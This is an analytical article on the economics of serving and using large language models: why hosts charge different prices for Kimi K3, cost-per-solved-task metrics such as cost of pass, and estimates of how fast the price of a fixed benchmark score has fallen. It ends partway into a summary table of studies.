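Numerical precision probably explains little of the difference in Kimi K3's price between hosts. Moonshot adapted the model to 4-bit weights in the later stages of training, so hosts have little left to save by storing the weights in fewer bits. They could still compress the attention layers, which use 16 bits per weight in the reference copy that Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes.

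Hardware could explain much more. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts the cost per million tokens at 8 cents on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, 10 cents on the B300 and 26 cents on AMD's MI355X. The gap between the two Nvidia chips grows with speed. At 161 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* reports 6.5 cents on the GB300 and 30 cents on the B300. Wickham's table does not list each host's chips, so nobody can adjust its prices for hardware.

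Hosts sell idle capacity at a discount to customers who can wait. Doubleword charges $3 for fresh input to *Kimi K3* in real time, $2.15 with a delay and $1.50 for jobs that may take 24 hours. A host that is often idle could also cut its standard price to attract traffic.

Contracts add a cost unrelated to computing. Under the licence that Moonshot AI published with the weights, a hosting company needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from the model. A host that charges $1.13 and pays 30% keeps 79 cents, the same as a small host that charges 79 cents and owes nothing.

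But the licence does not determine the price. DigitalOcean has an agreement with Moonshot, according to Exploring ChatGPT, and still charges less than Moonshot does. The small host umans has no agreement and pays Moonshot nothing, but its blog post *Kimi K3 from day zero* lists the same output and cache-read prices that Moonshot charges.

Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to win customers. Some more expensive hosts have raised money from investors too. DeepInfra, which charges only 5% less than Moonshot, announced a funding round of $107 million.

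### Wickham's self-hosting estimate

Wickham used Claude to estimate what it would cost to run Kimi K3 himself. A server with eight B300 chips costs $550,000, or about $17,000 a month on a three-year loan at 8% interest. Space in a data centre adds $3,750, bandwidth $600 and power about $700. With some smaller items, the total comes to roughly $23,000 a month.

He took a throughput of 6,000 tokens per second per chip from SemiAnalysis, which makes 48,000 for the server and 124 billion tokens in a 30-day month. At 75% utilisation, the server would process about 93 billion:

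> $23,000 ÷ 93,300 million tokens ≈ $0.25 per million tokens

Six hosts charge $1.13, or 4.5 times as much. Wickham describes the result as crude, and several of its assumptions favour a low cost.

The mix of tokens matters most. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* counts input and output together. Its test replays real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* explains. Wickham is therefore right to compare the result with a price that includes caching, but his ratio of 20 input tokens per output token is probably too low for this workload. At that ratio, 48,000 tokens per second would include almost 2,300 output tokens, while the highest rate that umans cites for an eight-chip B300 server is 1,568, which Wafer reached with short prompts.

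The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had 294 input tokens per output token. If SemiAnalysis's sessions were similar, the matching price is about 47 cents at Moonshot's rates, or 1.9 times the estimated cost, and 17 cents at Wafer's rates, about 30% below it.

Without caching, the server processes far fewer tokens per second. Umans tested an eight-chip B300 server on requests with 8,192 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and reached 907 output tokens per second. Including input, that is about 8,300 tokens per second, a sixth of Wickham's figure. The cost rises to $1.42 per million tokens. For the same requests, Moonshot would charge $4.31 per million and Wafer $1.29. Umans ran these tests within days of the model's release, so later software may well be faster.

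The throughput figure is also based on each user receiving 50 tokens per second, about half the speed of the cheapest hosts on OpenRouter. SemiAnalysis measured two-thirds of that throughput at 100 tokens per second per user and one-third at 200.

Wickham adds that renting the chips for around $4 an hour would cost about the same as buying the server. But in late November, EconoTimes reported a price of $10.85 an hour for a B300. At that rate, eight chips cost about $62,500 a month.

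He leaves out staff, which Red Hat calls an often overlooked part of the cost. An engineer at $15,000 a month would raise the estimate to 41 cents if the company has one server, while ten such engineers looking after 100 servers would add less than two cents. Having only one server also leaves customers without service whenever it fails. Umans recommends groups of four servers, with extra groups as backup, but a host that follows this advice needs enough traffic to fill them all.

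Traffic has the largest effect. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the result at two levels of utilisation.

| Assumption | Cost per million tokens at 75% | Cost per million tokens at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wickham's figures | $0.25 | $0.92 |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.37 | $1.37 |
| 200 tokens per second for each user | $0.73 | $2.74 |
| One engineer for one server | $0.41 | $1.53 |
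| Chips rented at $10.85 an hour | $0.67 | $2.51 |

At 20% utilisation, Wickham's server costs almost as much per token as the $1.13 price. The host needs about 40% utilisation to break even at 47 cents, the price for a more typical coding session. At Wafer's 17 cents, the server would lose money even at full load.

Wafer may not be losing money. Wickham's server costs about $4 per chip-hour, but SemiAnalysis puts the cost to a very large owner at $2.26. At $2.26, the same workload costs about 14 cents per million tokens at 75% utilisation. A low-priced host with good contracts and steady traffic could make a small profit at prices where a newcomer would lose money.

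### The argument from competition

Wickham argues that buyers mostly choose on cost, which forces hosts to compete on price. He concludes that token prices are "reasonably accurate measurements of the underlying cost". This is hard to reconcile with his figures, since the most common price is 4.5 times his cost estimate. They better support the weaker claim that a host with enough traffic can charge Moonshot's rates without a subsidy.

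Competition has pushed prices down. When the weights came out in July, Willison (2026) noted that most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot. By November, 13 of 21 hosts charged less than Moonshot. The six hosts at $1.13 are weaker evidence than six independent prices would be, because five of them charge exactly what Moonshot charges for all three kinds of token.

Many customers also stay with expensive hosts. In late November, the ten offers at Moonshot's rates still accounted for 34% of Kimi K3's tokens on OpenRouter, while the six offers with the lowest average input price accounted for 48%. OpenRouter chooses the host for many requests based on price and speed, so these shares only partly reflect customers' preferences. But buyers can have good reasons to pay more. Wickham, whose company works with Baseten, vouches for its service but acknowledges that it is not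 the cheapest.

Results from He and colleagues support the same conclusion. For each model and task, they identified the cheapest host with accuracy within five points of the best and availability above 90%. Choosing that host saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive one. If competition had driven every price down to cost, savings this large would require equally large differences in cost between hosts. Posted prices barely changed during the 43-day study, although the best choice sometimes changed because a host failed, left the market or became less accurate.

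### What this implies for closed models

Even excluding AkashML, hosts charged blended prices from 59 cents to $1.30 for the same computation per token. Two closed models could therefore need the same computation even if one costs twice as much as the other. The price range may be wider for closed models, because a developer that controls who sells its model doesn't compete with other hosts offering the same weights.

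Kimi K3 also provides a rough benchmark for what a very large model costs to serve. On Wickham's mix, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.32, about what Alibaba charges for Kimi K3. If Opus 5.5 costs about as much to serve as Kimi K3, Anthropic earns a healthy margin on it. But the price is equally consistent with Opus 5.5 costing twice as much to serve and Anthropic accepting half the markup. Anthropic does not disclose the model's size, the chips it runs on or how many requests it processes together, so the comparison cannot show which case is true.

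Hosts' prices are even less informative about training costs, because a host downloads weights that someone else paid to create. Wickham puts the cost of training Kimi K3 at possibly several hundred million dollars, which Moonshot's investors have covered so far. If training cost $300 million and Moonshot received 30% of a price of $1.13 per million tokens, hosts would have to sell about 900 trillion tokens for Moonshot to recover that cost. A closed developer has to recover its training costs from its own sales, so its price can be higher than a host's even if both models cost the same to serve.

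## From the price of a token to the cost of a solved task

Even if every provider sold tokens at serving cost, the model with the lowest price per token would not always be the cheapest one to use for a task. Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some write several times as much as others before they answer. They also fail at different rates, and customers pay for failed attempts.

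### Counting the tokens

An anonymous website, *cost per task*, gives several models the same short passage to summarize. The request came to 66 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77 for GPT-5.5 and 112 for Claude Opus 4.8. At equal prices per token, the input would cost 70% more with Opus than with Gemini.

Such a difference can outweigh a lower price. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program that picks a model for each request, compares Alibaba's small model Qwen-3.5-9B with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Both cost 5 cents per million input tokens, and Qwen's output tokens are cheaper. The average request still cost 29% more with Qwen, because its tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens and it produced more output.

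Output length varies even more. In the summary test, GPT-5.5 wrote 76 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 296, including hidden reasoning. Averaged over input and output, tokens cost about $18 per million with GPT-5.5 and $10 with Gemini, but the finished summary cost 0.27 cents with GPT-5.5 and 0.37 cents with Gemini.

In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of answering benchmark questions across runs with reasoning turned on. The share is lower for agents because they repeatedly process long conversations as input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output of all kinds, including reasoning, made up about half of the cost when Kimi K3 fixed bugs.

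Open-weight models have often needed more tokens than closed ones. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. Some therefore cost more per question despite their cheaper tokens.

Long reasoning doesn't always lead to an answer. In *OckBench* (2025), OpenAI's models generally wrote more on harder problems, and often wrote a great deal on problems they almost never solved. A failed attempt can therefore cost as much as a successful one, or more.

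### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compared the list prices and total costs of eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. But *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that this study analysed cost separately from quality and ran each model at only one reasoning setting. Some of the models that cost more than their list prices suggested may also have given better answers.

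Results from October 2026 show a reversal between models of nearly equal ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its Intelligence Index on leading models at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort setting | Price per million fresh input tokens | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $4 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $10 | 57 | $6.24 |
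| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $2 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $4 | 35 | $0.98 |

At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost 61% more per task than GPT-6 Astra, although its input and output tokens cost 60% less. If the mix of token types was similar, Opus 5.5 must have used roughly four times as many tokens. The same calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol gives a factor of about four.

Opus 5.5 also appears at two very different places on the chart, because going from low to maximum effort raises its score by 23 points and its cost tenfold, with no change in the price per token. *The Price of Thinking* therefore treats each combination of model and effort setting as a separate product.

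### Cost of pass

*Cost-of-Pass*, by Erol and colleagues at Stanford, defines the cost of pass as the expected cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. To see why, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability R, regardless of earlier attempts. The customer makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − R, must start again. The expected number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R. If a model never succeeds, its cost of pass is infinite.

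The success rate depends on the customer's instructions as well as the model. In one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Kimi K3 had to fix a bug in a Python library for astronomy. Given only the original bug report, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With structured instructions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time across all effort settings. Structured instructions can therefore halve the cost of pass at low effort, provided they don't make each attempt more expensive.

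The *frontier* cost of pass is the lowest cost of getting a problem solved. For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert, then average over the problems in a benchmark. They assume that the expert is nearly always right, so the expert's cost is hourly pay multiplied by the time needed. For AIME, an American mathematics contest, they use the 12 minutes per problem that the contest rules allow. Including the expert keeps the frontier cost finite even when no model can solve a problem.

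The researchers tested ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. For five of them, the table shows the expected dollar cost per problem when the customer uses either that model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper for the problem.

| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000048 | 18.58 | 3.38 | 15.33 |
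| GPT-4o | 0.0023 | 14.07 | 0.96 | 14.01 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.019 | 8.07 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0018 | 14.57 | 0.21 | 3.41 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.0011 | 8.18 | 0.76 | 2.03 |

All the models can add two-digit numbers, so the one with the cheapest tokens solves that task at the lowest cost, and o1 costs about 400 times as much. On AIME, the reasoning models (o1, R1 and o3-mini) cost far less per solved problem than the others, despite their long answers. Without reasoning models, the frontier cost there would have been about five times as high.

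Most of the cost in the AIME and GPQA columns is the human expert's pay. Llama's tokens cost almost nothing, so its $15.33 on AIME mainly reflects how many problems the expert still has to solve. The gaps between models in these columns therefore depend heavily on the assumed hourly rate, and they would be much smaller for a customer who pays experts half as much.

Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a program asks a model the same question several times and chooses the most common answer. With three or four votes, this did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six benchmarks. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so they lower the cost per solved task only if they more than triple the success rate, which is impossible for a problem that the model already solves more than a third of the time. They had more success asking a model to estimate a token budget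 before it answers, which reduced the frontier cost by half on GPQA Diamond and by a sixth on AIME.

### Retries and checking

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate assumes that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that fails a task once may fail it every time. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark at 10 cents per attempt, it might have an even chance on every task, in which case repeated attempts solve each one for an average of 20 cents. Or it might solve the same half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case retries would only add to the cost.

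Erol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating the success rate separately for each task. Published comparisons often divide the average cost of an attempt by the overall score instead. If each attempt costs 10 cents and a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, this method gives 20 cents per solved task. Repeating every task until the model solves it would cost an average of 11 cents for the easy tasks and $1 for the hard ones, or about 56 cents overall. The 20-cent figure is the correct spending per solved task when the customer tries each task once and accepts that some remain unsolved.

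The formula also assumes that the customer can recognise a correct answer for free. An automatic test can often do this for code, but someone has to read a legal summary. If each check costs k, the cost of pass becomes

> (cost of an attempt + k) ÷ probability of success

Excluding checks, a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time has a cost of pass of 40 cents, compared with 33 cents for one that costs 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If each attempt also needs a $1 check, the figures rise to $4.40 and $1.44. A high success rate therefore saves more money when checks are more expensive.

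If nobody checks the answers, mistakes cause costs elsewhere, so *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts a dollar price on each error. On hard mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents. But they are slow, and waiting also has a cost. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100.

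### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon's comparison of its open-weight model Ergo with Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much these assumptions matter. Amazon (2026) tested both on a private set of software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo solved 65.4% on the first attempt, and Opus 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that an attempt with Ergo cost $1.41 on average, a tenth of the cost with Opus. An Opus attempt therefore cost about $14.10.

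The cost of pass is $1.41 ÷ 0.654, or $2.16, for Ergo and $14.10 ÷ 0.853, or $16.53, for Opus. Opus costs 10 times as much as Ergo per attempt, but about 7.7 times as much per solved task. The gap shrinks further if someone has to review each attempt. At $10 per review, a solved task costs about $17 with Ergo and $28 with Opus, and above about $40 per review Opus is cheaper.

Many companies would not keep retrying, but would have a developer repair whatever the model got wrong. If a repair costs H dollars, the expected cost of a finished task is

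> Ergo: $1.41 + 0.346 × H
>
> Opus 5.5: $14.10 + 0.147 × H

The two costs are equal when the repair cost H is about $64, or 4.5 times the price of an Opus attempt. That pays for 38 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, so Opus is cheaper if the average repair takes longer. This assumes that repairs cost the same for both models. The tasks that Opus fails may be harder to repair, which would favour Ergo.

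A company with a reliable automatic test can also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. Chen, Zaharia and Zou described this kind of cascade in *FrugalGPT* in 2023, as *The Price of Thinking* recounts. The table assumes that Opus can solve every task that Ergo solves, so the combination reaches the same 85.3% as Opus alone.

| Cost of a repair | Ergo, then a developer | Opus 5.5, then a developer | Ergo, then Opus 5.5, then a developer |
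|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.33 | $17.04 | $9.23 |
| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 | $15.70 |
| $200 | $70.61 | $43.50 | $35.69 |

With a free test, the combination is always about $7.80 cheaper than Opus alone. If a person has to check each result, Opus alone becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $23, because the combination requires more checks.

Amazon's figures also depend on its choice of tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Ergo cost a tenth as much per attempt on these tests too, its cost of pass would be about a tenth of Opus's on DeepSWE but almost a third on the long tasks.

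The tenfold difference in cost doesn't hold for all work either. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens, a quarter of Opus's rate, and $3 per million output tokens, about a seventh of Opus's rate. Both gaps are smaller than tenfold, so Opus probably used more tokens in Amazon's test. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran one job on both models, turning a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost 21 to 35 cents and Opus $1.04, only three to five times as much. This time Ergo needed 22 calls to Opus's 19, wrote 23% more output, and returned 20 verified links to Opus's 32. A single run proves little, but it shows that the ratio can change with the task.

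### What is a point of capability?

Cost of pass works for tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. Charts usually show a percentage or an index score instead, and dividing dollars by points is a misleading way to compare models because a free model with a score of 1 would rank first. In the October results, GPT-6.1 Sol cost 2.3 cents per point, while Opus 5.5 cost 17 cents per point at maximum effort and 2.8 cents at low effort. By this measure, Opus is far more efficient when it reasons less.

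The average also doesn't show how many tokens additional points require. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran a small Qwen model with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model scored 53.0% with an average of 1,943 tokens per answer, or 37 tokens per point. With reasoning, it scored 77.1% with 8,728 tokens, or 113 per point. The additional 24.1 points therefore took 281 tokens each. High scores can be far more expensive. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000, a hundred times as much.

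The same percentage-point gain reflects a different gain in ability depending on the starting score. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert each score Y to ln(Y / (1 − Y)) before relating it to price. On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. The conversion makes it easier to fit a trend, but dividing the converted score by dollars isn't meaningful, since a score of 50% becomes zero.

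Scales that combine many benchmarks often have an arbitrary zero point too. According to *llm benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for benchmark difficulty, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a task costs $1 with a model at 130 and $2 with a model at 150, the cheaper model delivers 130 points per dollar and the other 75. If Epoch AI had set every score 120 points lower, the figures would be 10 and 15, and the ranking would reverse. Ratios of scores on such a scale are therefore not meaningful, though differences can be.

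A point on the Artificial Analysis index can stand for very different achievements. Under the weights in the firm's methodology, a model can gain one point in any of these ways:

| Test | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | about 5 more of 70 tasks solved |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 100 more of 1,000 questions answered correctly |
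| AA-Omniscience, hallucination part | 5% | a hallucination rate 20 percentage points lower |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | a rating about 133 points higher |

The Briefcase rating comes mostly from comparing pairs of submissions, as in a chess ranking, so it measures how well a model performs against other models rather than how much work it completes. A buyer who needs correct physics calculations has no reason to value these four improvements equally.

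Comparing costs at a fixed score, as analysts do when they track prices over time, avoids the division, but the result can depend heavily on the score chosen. Among the three models in the October table, GPT-6.1 Sol is the cheapest way to reach a score of 55, at $1.27. The cheapest way to reach 57 is GPT-6 Astra at $6.24, nearly five times as much, and the cheapest way to reach 58 is Opus 5.5 at $10.04. Effort settings between low and maximum might reach some of these scores for less.

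The strictest way to compare two models is to adjust effort or the number of attempts until both solve the same share of the same tasks, then compare what was spent. With an automatic test and independent attempts, retrying each failed task once would raise Ergo's success rate to 88%, at an average cost of $1.90 per task. Opus solves 85.3% at about seven times the cost. But if Ergo fails on the same tasks every time, it never reaches Opus's level and no matched comparison is possible. Running each task several times would show whether Ergo's failures repeat, which an average score can't show.

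### How benchmark operators report cost

Artificial Analysis and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, both report what a customer would pay. ARC Prize says it uses retail prices, not the provider's margin or its own costs. For models sold by several companies, Artificial Analysis uses the developer's rate or the median across providers. Both charts therefore include the effects of margins, subsidies and discounts.

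When Artificial Analysis introduced its cost per task in June 2026, it defined the figure as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. The firm now gives each test's cost the same weight as its score, which makes a large difference because some tests have many more tasks than others. One of the nine current tests consists of 3,000 short knowledge questions, which would count for 58% of a simple average but count for 15% with the weighting. Long agent tasks therefore have much more influence on the weighted figure.

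The result is the cost of an attempted task, whether or not the model solves it. Artificial Analysis scores first attempts, so failures add to the cost and lower the score separately. Dividing the cost by the index score doesn't give a cost of pass, because parts of the index are ratings and hallucination rates rather than shares of tasks solved. Calculating a cost of pass requires the cost and success rate on each test.

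Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Artificial Analysis calculates costs from each model's own tokens but reports speed in tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer, so that speeds are comparable across models. Multiplying the published speed by the list price therefore gives the wrong spending per second for a model whose own tokenizer produces a different number of tokens from the same text.

ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which shows how its score rises with cost. It runs each test once and caps spending at $10,000 per run. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the chart shows only systems below that amount, and tasks that a model did not finish count as wrong. The cap excludes methods that might score higher for more money, so the highest score on the chart may not be the highest a model can reach.

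Costs from different ARC tests are not directly comparable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task, or 83 cents per solved task. The o3 preview's cheaper run on ARC-AGI-1 cost $263 per solved task. That is about 300 times as much, but the tests contain different puzzles, and the competition entry's developers built it specifically for this kind of puzzle.

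Some of the costs are estimates. When a model has no public price yet, ARC Prize sometimes uses the price of a related model. *ARC-AGI-2* puts the o3 preview's most expensive run at $20,000 per task, while Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000 for o3 at high effort. On a logarithmic cost axis with a tick at each power of ten, that difference would move the model most of the way from one tick to the next.

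## How fast the price of a fixed capability is falling

Estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year, mostly because analysts choose different scores and periods. Better technology causes only part of the fall, since cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices. Separating the three effects takes assumptions that are hard to check.

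### Epoch AI's thresholds

In its March 2025 study, Epoch AI used six benchmarks. Each time a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any model before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these prices, which assumes that the price falls by the same factor every year. It left out reasoning models because their long answers make a price per token misleading.

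The table shows the price over time of reaching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Prices are per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

| Cheapest model so far | Date | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
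| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of 313 in 21 months, or a factor of about 27 per year. Epoch AI reports a factor of 40 per year because its fitted line starts at $53, above the first price, and ends at 8 cents, below the last. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first 14 months. Between May and December 2024, the lowest price fell only from 13 cents to 12.

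Across all thresholds, prices fell by a median factor of 50 a year, or 200 when the researchers excluded prices from before 2024. At the slow end, the price of matching the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the coding test HumanEval fell from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months, a factor of about 9 a year.

The factor of 900 is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. It is calculated from four prices over seven months: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and 12 cents. The last is the price of Phi 4, a small model that scored exactly 53%. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at 48 cents and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents, and the same calculation would give a factor of about 150 a year. A one-point difference can easily be due to chance, since Epoch AI's scores on this benchmark differed from Artificial Analysis's by an average of 2.9 points.

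Measuring over short periods also produces extreme annual rates. According to Woolf's timeline, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Sol scored 55 to Astra's 57 at a fifth of the cost per task. If costs kept falling at that pace, they would be billions of times lower after a year. Epoch AI warns that its fastest trends are recent and may not last.

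An earlier estimate, *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It tracked the price of scoring 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-3 reached that score at $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and three years later Llama 3.2 3B reached it at 6 cents. The price fell by a factor of 1,000, or a factor of 10 a year. At a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached, the price fell by a factor of 62 in about 20 months, or roughly a factor of 12 a year. Appenzeller lists competition between hosts of open models among the causes, along with better chips, software and training, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

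### Counting tokens as well as prices

Gundlach and colleagues published *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They measure the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, which lets them include reasoning models.

The researchers recovered old prices from copies of Artificial Analysis's website in the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they took the lowest input and output prices from any provider and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. They added a data point each time a model's price changed, so their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 points from 93 models.

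With Y as the benchmark score, they fit this equation:

> log(cost of the run) = a + b × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + c × time

The coefficient b measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date, and c measures how the cost of a fixed score changes over time. If costs fall, c is negative. With natural logarithms and time in years, a c of −1.67 means that the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year.

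The main results exclude any model that had a worse score and a higher cost than an earlier model, since a customer who cares about price would not choose the later one. The table gives the factors by which costs fell each year.

| Benchmark | Good-value models | 90% confidence interval | Good-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
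| AIME practice problems (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software result is weak because it comes from only 13 data points and its interval includes rising costs. Caching adds uncertainty because cached input makes up a significant part of the cost on that benchmark, and the researchers used current cache prices because they had no historical ones.

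The yearly rate also varies widely with level of ability. The researchers grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score and found that the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. They suggest that developers of strong models made more use of mixture-of-experts designs and of distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large one.

How each series begins probably contributes too. The first model to reach a new high score is usually an expensive flagship, so the lowest price drops steeply when the first small model catches up. By April 2024, several cheap models could already reach the low scores, so later models had less room to undercut them.

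### Competition, hardware and algorithms

To separate technical progress from changes in margins, Gundlach and colleagues turn to open-weight models. Any company can host one, so competition should keep its price near the cost of serving it. If that holds, open models get cheaper only when serving them gets cheaper, and a faster fall among all models points to shrinking margins. Dividing the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in chips leaves the contribution of better algorithms:

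> fall for all models = shrinking margins × cheaper hardware × better algorithms

Applied to the good-value models, the published figures give these yearly factors:

| Factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Shrinking margins (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms (what remains) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

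The paper's estimate that algorithms make inference about 3 times cheaper each year comes from the last row. Here "algorithms" includes better training data, smaller models, lower numerical precision and better scheduling of requests, although the last two make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations. The 90% confidence intervals for the two estimates are about 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8.

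The calculation requires hosts' markups on open models to be stable, but they don't have to be zero. A host that always charges 4.5 times its cost has the same price trend as one that makes no profit. If markups had halved during the 19 months of data, that alone would have lowered prices by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the factor left for algorithms on GPQA Diamond would shrink from 3.2 to 2.1. If hosts sold below cost at first and raised their markups later, algorithms improved faster than estimated.

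The price of an open model can change quickly even when its weights don't. In July 2026 most hosts of Kimi K3 matched Moonshot's price, and by November the cheapest charged about half as much. The cut may come partly from better serving software and partly from thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues count every price cut as a new data point, so cuts like these would steepen their open-weight trend whatever the cause. They also leave out price increases, which they attribute to cheap hosts dropping old models. If some hosts raised prices because they had been losing money, leaving those increases out removes evidence that margins were unstable.

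In 2025, a reader on the forum LessWrong questioned the link between price and cost in an early version of the work by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. The researchers agreed that many hosts probably set prices for fast service, which costs more to provide than the cheapest possible service. They hoped that using the lowest price for each model would limit the problem. A general shift toward faster or slower service would still change prices, even if algorithms stayed the same.

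That early version dealt with hardware differently, comparing the mid-2025 prices of old and new models. Hosts ran all of them on current chips by then, so hardware improvements had little effect on the comparison. Among open models grouped by score, the price of the cheapest in each group fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, averaging about 12. A regression on all open models gave a factor of only 3 to 4 a year. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so customers whose models write long answers gained less.

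The hardware correction in the later paper is also uncertain. The paper assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis it cites is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would leave a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms on GPQA Diamond.

Hosts' actual savings from hardware depend on when they replace their chips, so they could be much larger than either figure. SemiAnalysis found that at moderate speed a GB200 produces DeepSeek-R1's tokens at about a seventh of an H100's cost. If new chips halved hosts' costs each year, algorithms would account for only the remaining factor of 2.3.

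Two other results point to slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy use by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a gain of 3.1 times between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant, or about 1.8 times a year. When Gundlach and colleagues include all open models instead of only those that offered good value, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score falls by a factor of 1.2 a year, which is less than the assumed improvement in chips. They say developers of the other models may have aimed for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test. A yearly gain of 2 to 4 times from algorithms is plausible for the best-value open models but too high for open models in general.

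### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Price per token at an MMLU score of 42 | 2021–2024 | 10 |
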